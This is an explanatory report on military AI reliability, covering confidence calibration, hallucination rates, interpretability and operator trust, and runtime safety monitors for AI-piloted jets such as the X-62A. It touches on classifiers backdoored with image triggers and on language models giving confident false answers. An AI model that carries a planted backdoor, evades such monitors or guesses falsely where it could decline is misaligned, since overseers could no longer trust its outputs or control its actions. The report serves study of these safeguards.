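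A third approach tries to detect the switch itself. *Open Horizons* (2025) sets out the usual rule. Software computes a score s(x) that should be high when an image x is unlike the training data. If s(x) is at or below a threshold τ, the software gives the most likely label, and otherwise it answers "unknown". Developers often set τ so that the software accepts 95% of familiar images. The simplest score uses the model's confidence in its most likely label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as a starting point but warned that the confidence number is misleading on its own.

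The results are poor when the unfamiliar objects resemble the familiar ones. In *TriScore* (2026), three of the better methods accepted 48% to 50% of images of unknown classes, averaged over four tests, while accepting 95% of the known ones. The simple baseline accepted 12% of unknown handwritten digits but 70% of unknown objects in one set of photographs. Military vehicles are probably closer in difficulty to the photographs. Detectors can also fail by treating an unknown object as background and giving it no score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the usual tests of object detectors obscure such cases.

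Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer. Developers choose an error rate they can tolerate, rank labelled test images by the model's confidence, and find the lowest confidence threshold at which the error among accepted images, plus a statistical margin, stays within that limit. The model answers when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise outputs "don't know". *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tested this on a network that labelled small photographs with about 93.5% accuracy. With the limit set at 1%, the network answered on 79% of test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those, although its ability to recognise images had not improved.

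### Radar images

Work on radar suggests that these methods help military recognition in familiar conditions and lose much of their value elsewhere. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes a small test, similar to the Air Force one, that used the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles. The researchers trained classifiers on images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees and tested them at 30 degrees, which changes a vehicle's radar signature considerably. In a separate test, they trained the software on seven of the ten vehicle types and checked whether it could flag the other three as unknown. It did this much better when it had more training examples of each known type, but armed forces usually lack such examples for enemy equipment.

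A classifier can be less accurate even on a different vehicle of the same type. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), a network correctly classified 90.5% of test images showing individual vehicles it had trained on, but only 84.1% of those showing vehicles with other serial numbers. A better training method raised both figures by about six points but did not narrow the gap.

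*Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021) directly measured calibration for automotive radar. The original network was severely overconfident. Corrections similar to temperature scaling greatly reduced the overconfidence while keeping accuracy similar, but the corrected network was still overconfident in a second environment that was less like the training data. Ovadia's team found the same pattern in photographs.

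Confidence can also be too low, as it was for the patched cars in the ARMOR experiments. A system that refers low-confidence detections to people would have sent them many correct ones, so an enemy who can't fool the reviewers may still be able to overwhelm them.

### A thousand detections and two hundred checks

An invented example shows how much calibration can help a headquarters with limited staff. A model produces 1,000 detections a day, of which 900 are correct. Reviewers have time to check 200, and they correct every error they see. The model is right on 95% of the 800 detections from a familiar viewing angle and 70% of the 200 from an unusual one, so it makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second.

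At first the model reports a confidence of 0.95 for every case, so the reviewers choose cases at random and find about 20 errors. The other 80 errors go uncorrected into decisions. Temperature scaling then lowers every score to 0.90. This reduces the calibration error from five points to zero but doesn't help the reviewers, because every case still has the same score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows more generally that rescaling confidence rarely changes which cases rank as least certain.

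If the developers calibrate each viewing angle separately, the scores become 0.95 and 0.70. Accuracy is still 90%, but the reviewers now know to check the cases scored 0.70.

| Confidence scores | Cases people check | Errors they catch | Errors that reach a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for everything | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.90 for everything | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.95 and 0.70, same amount of review | 200 | 60 | 40 |
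| 0.95 and 0.70, same number of errors | 67 | 20 | 80 |

The headquarters can use the improvement to halve its mistakes or to cut review by two thirds. It can also keep all its reviewers busy and process 3,000 detections a day in the same proportions. The error rate then stays at 8%, but 240 errors a day reach a decision instead of 80. The calibration method does not determine which of these options the headquarters chooses.

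Rescaling matters more when the system uses a fixed threshold. If software refers every case with confidence below 0.92 to a person, the original model refers nothing and all 100 errors go unreviewed. After temperature scaling, it refers all 1,000 cases, five times what the staff can handle. With separate calibration, it refers the 200 cases from the unusual angle.

### Automation bias

Unlike the perfect reviewers assumed in the example, real ones are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The American crew followed the system's recommendation and fired, killing both airmen, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A Royal Air Force inquiry found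 several causes, including the Patriot's method of classifying targets, the rules for firing, and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. The case therefore can't show how much automation bias contributed, or whether seeing a confidence score would have made the crew hesitate.

People can also trust automation too little. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Browne and Bailey report that military users have either trusted automation blindly or rejected its advice outright, depending on how the system presents itself and what feedback it gives.

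Calibrated scores should reduce both mistakes, because they give operators a reason to trust some outputs more than others. They may also make reviewers more alert. In the example, the share of wrong cases in the queue rises from 10% to 30%, and people probably look harder when they often find errors. But if reviewers miss half the errors in the queue, separate calibration prevents 20 errors a day instead of 40. No one reviews the 800 high-confidence detections, which still contain 40 errors.

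In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Luke Cropsey suggests restricting AI to narrow uses, so that operators still have a fair idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which is an advantage where calibration is likely to fail, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. A coordinate given to the nearest metre looks certain even when the software has no good basis for it, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators too deferential.

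### How often language models guess

Language models usually answer in sentences, without a confidence score, so researchers often test whether they decline to answer when they don't know. A plausible falsehood given instead is usually called a hallucination. The firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers, on the grounds that ordinary marking rewards a model for attempting every question. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

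The rate can change greatly from one model to the next. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. If two models each answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, one with a 92% rate would give 46 wrong answers and decline four times, while one with a 51% rate would give about 26 wrong answers and decline about 24 times.

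Knowing a lot and declining to answer when in doubt are separate abilities. Some models lose accuracy when they guess less, but Artificial Analysis found no such loss in GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the second-highest accuracy on the test in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but accuracy does not measure how often a model guesses. The overall index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination, so a developer seeking the top rank still has some reason to let its models guess.

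Military commentary tends to cite older numbers than these. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries. Those figures come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that are now well over a year old. GPT-6 Astra's 51% suggests that the concern still holds, though the two tests measure different things.

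None of these tests resembles targeting. AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions with known answers, whereas an intelligence officer is more likely to ask whether two reports describe the same launcher, or whether a building is still a barracks, when the evidence conflicts and the enemy may have planted some of it. The test also records only whether a model answers or declines, so it doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether claims the model calls "probable" turn out to be true 60% of the time or 90%. A model in a military system can also search databases, which may make it guess less or may lead it to repeat an old record confidently.

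Differences between models also cause problems when one model quickly replaces another. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Staff who have learned that one model's confident answers are nearly always sound could soon be using another that guesses far more often, with little time to learn the difference.

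### Is calibration the most benign technique?

Robustness training lets a weapon recognise more targets, whereas calibration only marks the cases in which the machine should stop and ask. Had the missile-detection program been calibrated, it would have reported 25% confidence, and few officers would have fired on that. In its AI Forge agenda, DARPA also asks for models that defer when unsure.

But the same score that is used to decide when a system should stop can be used to decide when it should carry on. Suppose an army will only field a system with an error rate of 1% or less. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network, which is wrong on about 6.5% of images, would fail that test. With selective prediction, the army could use the same network without human review on nearly four fifths of cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed their method for "mission-critical applications" such as self-driving cars,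 and the same reasoning applies to weapons. The benign view is therefore right about a system already in service if its rules and pace stay fixed. It is a much weaker prediction of what armies will do with better calibration, because they can change both.

Calibration is also neutral about how much caution is enough. Let p be the probability that an object is a launcher, C the cost of striking something else, and M the cost of letting a real launcher go. Striking has the lower expected cost when

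(1 − p) × C < p × M, which means p > C / (C + M).

A commander who considers a wrong strike 19 times as bad as a missed launcher should hold fire unless the probability that the target is a launcher is above 0.95, while one who considers them equally bad needs only 0.5. Better calibration helps both make decisions that match their priorities. The rule leaves out the option of asking someone, which a drone may not have if the enemy has jammed its link. Its response then depends on whether its designers set it to hold fire or go ahead when in doubt.

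Calibrated confidence scores don't catch some errors, including those caused by outdated intelligence. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings said that US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed people, not AI. Even if a classifier had identified the building's shape correctly, with perfectly calibrated confidence, the strike would still have been wrong. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These comparisons would also tell a system when to stop, but unlike calibration,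 they would check whether the military's records are correct.

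## Interpretability, explanations and operators' trust

Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't show which features of an image produced a label. Suppose a detector reports with 93% confidence that an object in a forest is a missile launcher. It may have recognised the shape of the vehicle, or the muddy track that led up to every launcher in its training images. Tests on similar images can't distinguish these possibilities, but using the detector in a desert would. Interpretability methods are supposed to reveal the difference before the detector is used there. But "interpretability" covers several kinds of work, and success in one is weak evidence of success in another.

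### What the word covers

In its loosest sense, interpretability means showing the user an explanation. For the launcher, the screen might display "long vehicle with a raised tube", or three earlier images that the software treats as similar. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, reports that researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried the second approach with chest X-rays. Their software looked for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, and showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how it had decided. The radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the condition, so understanding a model does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

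Feature attribution measures which parts of an input affected the output. A simple version covers up a region R of an image x and records how far the model's confidence f falls:

importance of R = f(x) − f(x with R covered).

If covering the vehicle lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.88, its importance is 0.05. If covering the track lowers it to 0.30, the track's importance is 0.63, and the model relies mostly on the track to detect launchers. Software can repeat this for every region and colour the image by importance to produce a heatmap. The method fails when either of two cues is enough for the model, because covering one changes nothing and both look unimportant. It can also mislead because a grey square in a forest is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the square.

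Mechanistic interpretability traces the computation inside the model. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that rises when a track is present, and follow its influence on the launcher label. They then suppress the pattern without changing the image. If the model's confidence collapses, the pattern helped cause the label, and the researchers can predict that the model will also report launchers on empty tracks. A heatmap of one image does not support that prediction. In its AI Forge agenda, DARPA criticizes many current methods for establishing only that a feature mattered. It says military users need to know which mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress.

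### Finding faults before fielding

The simplest use of these explanations is to help engineers fix a model. An engineer who learns that a launcher detector relies on vehicle tracks can add pictures of launchers on tarmac and of tracks without launchers to the training data, then retrain the detector. Nobody has to trust the explanation, because the engineer can test the result.

One of two examples in Turek's 2021 slides is Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley. It compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier learned from in training, and can correct the label when they disagree. On a set of aircraft images it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%, which removes about one error in nine. It works best on classes that look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft. The same technique gained 1.4 percentage points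 on dogs and 2.7 on birds, so a civilian explanation method differs very little from a military recognition aid.

The other example concerns poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make a mistake whenever a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the image. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that alters images until the classifier errs. The alterations tend to resemble the trigger, so the user can crop out a suspicious piece and test whether it causes the same mistake in other images. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detection systems alone. The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so one enemy could exploit a backdoor planted by another.

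These are laboratory results, and the accuracy gains are small. But they improve recognition directly, whatever a tired operator makes of a heatmap.

### What DARPA learned about users

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, had a military purpose from the start and was mostly about the people using the system. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), autonomous systems will be less effective as long as they can't explain their actions to human users. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three lines of work: models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and research into what makes an explanation psychologically effective. They wanted users to trust the systems "appropriately", which presumably includes distrusting them when they are wrong.

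About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this preference doesn't show that the users made better decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and Turek considered them particularly valuable in edge cases. But interpreting them took mental effort, which could make performance worse.

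Trust rose most when people could advise the system as well as listen to it. In a self-driving project at Berkeley, advice written as rules made the car safer and made users trust it significantly more than explanations alone did.

Some of these findings conflict in combat. Explanations are most useful in the unusual cases where the machine errs, but the operator then also has the most to read and often the least time. One remedy is to let people choose how much detail they see, which improved both performance and engagement with the task in two studies by the National Intelligence University (2023). But the slides give no effect sizes, and people working alone at a computer, with nobody's life at stake, may not behave like the staff of a command post.

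### When an explanation improves a decision

Civilian experiments suggest that the crucial factor is whether users can check the explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* describes two experiments, in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions. Everyone received an AI score, and those who also received a heatmap of the regions behind it did better. The AI was equally accurate for both groups, but the heatmap showed users where to look, and they could then see for themselves whether there was a defect or lesion.

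Explanations can do harm when users cannot use them to verify a model's output. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 participants a faulty model, according to the *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when it came with a misleading explanation, although it made the same wrong decisions either way. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* concludes from earlier research that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify an output, and may otherwise raise confidence without raising accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone.

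*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. The more plainly an explanation exposed the AI's mistake, the less people over-relied on the AI, and those who knew it was wrong did not follow it. This part was exploratory and had only 31 new participants.

An invented example shows why trust is a poor measure of success. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 900 are correct. Without explanations, operators accept 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises those rates to 95% and 90%. An explanation that operators can check against the evidence also raises acceptance of correct recommendations to 95%, but it lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 20%.

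| What operators receive | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Persuasive explanation | 855 | 90 | 945 |
| Explanation they can check | 855 | 20 | 875 |

The persuasive explanation would score higher in a survey of trust or a count of approvals. An army that counted only the valid targets it struck might also favour it, because it adds 135 of them, the same number as the explanation that operators can check. But the persuasive explanation also leads to 40 more wrong strikes, while the checkable one leads to 30 fewer. Explanations can therefore make a targeting system more productive without making its users any better at judging its advice.

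### Experiments on strikes and mines

The most relevant military evidence comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Psychologists call this reluctance to rely on software algorithmic aversion. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. According to the *Black Box Warfare* abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants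 to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully.

The team found no evidence of automation bias, which seriously challenges critics who assume it. But the gap that closed was in approval, not accuracy, so the soldiers may have become better at recognising sound advice or just readier to approve anything that came with enough detail. The study compared software with human analysts, so it would not reveal whether soldiers deferred too much to both. Shereshevsky himself asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

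Operators may sometimes need to know only a simple fact about how a system behaves. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines in a simulation using automated target recognition, whose false-alarm rate changed partway through. Participants who knew about the change trusted the system more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed fairly steady. The rate seemed to influence how readily the other participants reported mines. Still, when false alarms were frequent, participants were worse at telling mines from other objects than when they had no automation.

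Explanations may be better at teaching operators when to use a system than at settling individual cases. A researcher named Druce told JED (2025), a magazine on electronic warfare, about tests with AI agents that performed well in some situations and badly in others. Users who received explanations understood more accurately how an agent worked, deployed it more effectively and trusted it more. All three effects were statistically significant, though this is the researcher's own summary. Hogue writes in a University of Oklahoma dissertation on detecting camouflaged objects that the assumption that transparency improves understanding, and through it trust and reliance, has not been sufficiently validated in realistic military settings.

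### Grounds for approving a system

Officials deciding whether to approve a system have months, compared with an operator's seconds, but they must answer for how it behaves in situations that nobody has encountered yet. Turek's slides suggest that explanations for policymakers and regulators should show that a system's pattern of decisions is defensible and complies with policy. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* examines a related problem for lawyers, which is how well the existing law of war fits models whose workings even their designers do not understand. An explanation could help establish what information an attack relied on, but not whether the attack was lawful.

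An official could rely on thorough testing without knowing how a system works, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But engineers who knew why a detector passed its tests in Europe would have better grounds for predicting whether it would work in the tropics.

Accuracy is also not always enough to get a system accepted. *AI explainibility and acceptance* (Richard, Habonneau and colleagues) reports that automatic target recognition has won hardly any acceptance in mine warfare, even though it performs nearly as well as human experts, because people find its predictions hard to understand. If this is right, a good explanation method could bring such a system into service without improving its error rate.

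Explanations help a commander less when a plan is unorthodox, because the advice that is easiest to explain in familiar terms is advice the commander would have accepted anyway. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether anyone would stake thousands of lives on a strategy they would expect to fail, given all their training and experience.

### Operational interpretability

The AI Forge agenda makes interpretability one of its three research areas, alongside control and adversarial robustness. DARPA calls the goal "operational interpretability", by which it means methods that work at scale, that others can verify, that suit particular users, and that prove themselves on tests relevant to military missions. It sets five challenges:

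- turning causal research into tools with which operators can predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour;
- finding the cause of a failure that appears only after many steps, without access to the model's internals;
- automating explanations for different users and for different kinds of sensor data;
- tracing the goals, plans, tool use and memory of AI agents;
- evaluating AI systems that make scientific discoveries, even when they surpass human experts.

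The last has little to do with weapons. The others are close to what safety researchers want for civilian models, and DARPA intended this overlap. It chose the challenges after a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and it hopes the companies will invest in the same research.

DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which would lead people to trust a system too much. For example, a language model could attribute a detection to a launcher's raised tube when the detector had responded to the track. The explanation would convince anyone who saw the tube in the image. Testers could expose the error by removing the tube from the image. If the detector's confidence didn't change, the explanation was false. The agenda therefore calls for continuous verification of automated explanations.

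Mechanistic interpretability has probably done very little for weapons so far, and the agenda is also the best guide to this question. DARPA calls recent causal research promising but describes it as academic proofs of concept. It adds that interpretability methods do not currently scale, and that explaining ever larger models can't keep depending on custom analysis by experts. Neither the agenda nor Turek's account of the earlier programme documents a weapon that entered service, or improved, because of mechanistic work. The practical gains on Turek's slides came from comparing visual evidence and altering images. This evidence is not conclusive, since an agency inviting proposals has reason to stress what is missing, and neither document would include classified projects.

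Interpretability could contribute more in the future, and may do so by helping people change models as well as understand them. DARPA suggests research on activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, for AI agents that deviate from their operator's intent during a mission. The method depends on knowing which signals to alter, so a reliable map of a model's mechanisms would help anyone who wanted to correct its behaviour, whatever their purpose.

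### Opacity as an obstacle in China

Chinese military writers have many of the same complaints. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on barriers to military AI. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of them. One article calls explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI's development, and another warns against using poorly explained algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Bresnick's table of concerns about trustworthiness has eight entries for explainability, more than for any other quality, though it lists examples and doesn't count how often each concern came up. The writers expect soldiers who distrust a system to use it badly or not at all.

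Many of these writers work outside the PLA, and Bresnick makes no claim about their influence. Their articles also predate nearly all military use of large language models. But if they are right about the obstacle, better interpretability would help remove it for China too. Chinese engineers can read published methods as easily as American engineers can, which is relevant to whether researchers should publish them. China is also working on the problem itself. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that researchers in Xian were building an air-combat system that could explain its decisions to humans.

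Transparency would not meet every objection. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, prefers that machines suggest actions and commanders make the final decisions, partly to protect against black-box errors, according to The Week (2025). Yet its main argument seems to be about responsibility. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper's archive for articles which state outright that human commanders have the last word when forces use AI. There were 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, though their share of AI coverage rose only from about 5% to 6%. The recurring reason is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly transparent model. Lim reads the articles as an institutional commitment, not as evidence of what officers privately believe.

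The PLA has also kept seeking AI systems despite doubts about their opacity. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including requests for software to support targeting decisions. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many of the projects were probably experiments. The PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, but inexperienced officers are less likely to notice when a fluent explanation is wrong.

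## Safety monitors and learned control in autonomous aircraft

Engineers can sometimes make a neural network safe enough to use without understanding how it works, by surrounding it with simpler software that blocks certain results. This method, called runtime assurance, helped make it possible for learned controllers to fly real fighter jets.

A learned controller usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. The resulting controller may fly very well, but nobody can list everything it might do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) says commercial aircraft have to meet a benchmark of one failure in a billion flight hours. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) notes that traditional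 methods could need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous controller is safe.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance checks the controller's actions one at a time.

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a steep roll to the left.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would take the aircraft.
3. If the aircraft could still stay within its limits afterwards, the action goes ahead unchanged.
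4. If not, a simple backup controller takes over, or software alters the action just enough to make it safe.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the danger has passed.

The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits and still be certain to break them. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and approaching it at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second every second. The car can avoid the wall only if

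d ≥ v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that waited until the car was 10 metres from an obstacle would brake too late. Aircraft rarely allow such a short formula, so the software often simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current position and steps in just before the manoeuvre would fail.

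Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are simple, but can leave the complex main controller largely unverified. Verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should supplement some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

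The best-established safety monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

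Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) were the system's main developers, and AFRL's earlier count is similar, at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by about 2021. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground has caused three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these, though that estimate is harder to check than a count of saves.

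Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter organisation, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 0.2%, provided that the tests were independent of each other and resembled real emergencies.

Auto GCAS waits until the last instant to intervene because fighter pilots fly low and manoeuvre hard, and a cautious system would keep interrupting them until they switched it off. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, praises a newer version that also prevents mid-air collisions for still letting pilots practise dogfighting at close quarters.

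### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) applied the same idea to an AI pilot. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* traces the programme to the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a simulated contest among eight research teams. An AI agent beat a human pilot in all five simulated matches, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that it had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aeroplane's structure. The developers added one before the AI flew a real jet.

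That jet was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded their agents onto it and flew it for several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft had two further layers of protection. The first was a set of "safety trips", which confine experiments to part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. If the experimental software crosses a limit, the trips turn it off and the aircraft handles like an ordinary F-16 again. The second was the safety pilots on board, who were in effect the backup controller and had enough room to recover once the software was off.

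The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023 the AI flew against a human pilot in another F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Hefron would not disclose who won, because the results were classified, but said the safety pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights.

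The flights show that an AI can fly safely within strict trips and with pilots on board. They don't prove the broader claim made by Edwards Air Force Base, where they took place, that aerospace can use such unpredictable software safely. By the 3/n rule, 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with pilots having to take over on as many as 14% of flights. No single version of the software flew all 21, because the team kept changing it.

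A safety pilot named Gray told The Air Current that the team was handing an aeroplane to "completely unproven robots", yet every test was rated low-risk, meaning it was no more dangerous than normally flying an F-16. An official quoted by AFRL called the trips key to faster testing. Because the protection did not depend on which agent was flying, the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems.

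Developers had already trained an agent in simulation that could beat a human, but they needed real flights to find the simulation's errors. Only in flight could they see how the agent would handle a real jet's delays and vibrations, or a human opponent half a mile away. Each flight also gave them data for improving the next agent. In 2025, students at the Air Force's test pilot school and engineers from Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test whether agents could learn to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then do it in the air.

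### Blending control instead of switching it

Safety trips end the experiment, which is a drawback for an aircraft that has to fight near its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Their software mixes the pilot's command with a backup command, in this case a level turn away from danger:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

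Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the region where the backup can still save it, and β sets how sharply the software reacts. At the edge, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. If β is 1, the pilot has about half the control when h is 0.7 and 95% when h is 3.

In September 2024 a pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The software kept the jet above a floor of 18,700 feet and inside a virtual fence, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the fence. But the jet exceeded its g limit by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the mathematical model assumes. The safety guarantee is proved for that model, so it holds only approximately for the aircraft. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

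A human pilot flew in these tests, though the software could equally supervise an AI. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a related filter to a neural network, but only in a simulated X-62A.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

By July 2026, AI agents were also flying standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. Pilots in the cockpit could take control by flipping a switch. DARPA (2026) plans to use these jets to test several agents together and to teach pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

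The Air Force is already testing such aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, and the company emphasised that the piloting was semiautonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). By July 2026 both the YFQ-44A and its rival, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had production contracts, and the YFQ-44A had fired an air-to-air missile (The Aviationist, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). In October the Air Force controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air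 combat maneuvers*). The YFQ-42A then fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, as *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on December 1.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) fly autonomously, but a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons", according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Before the July test, engineers checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operators' weapon commands precisely.

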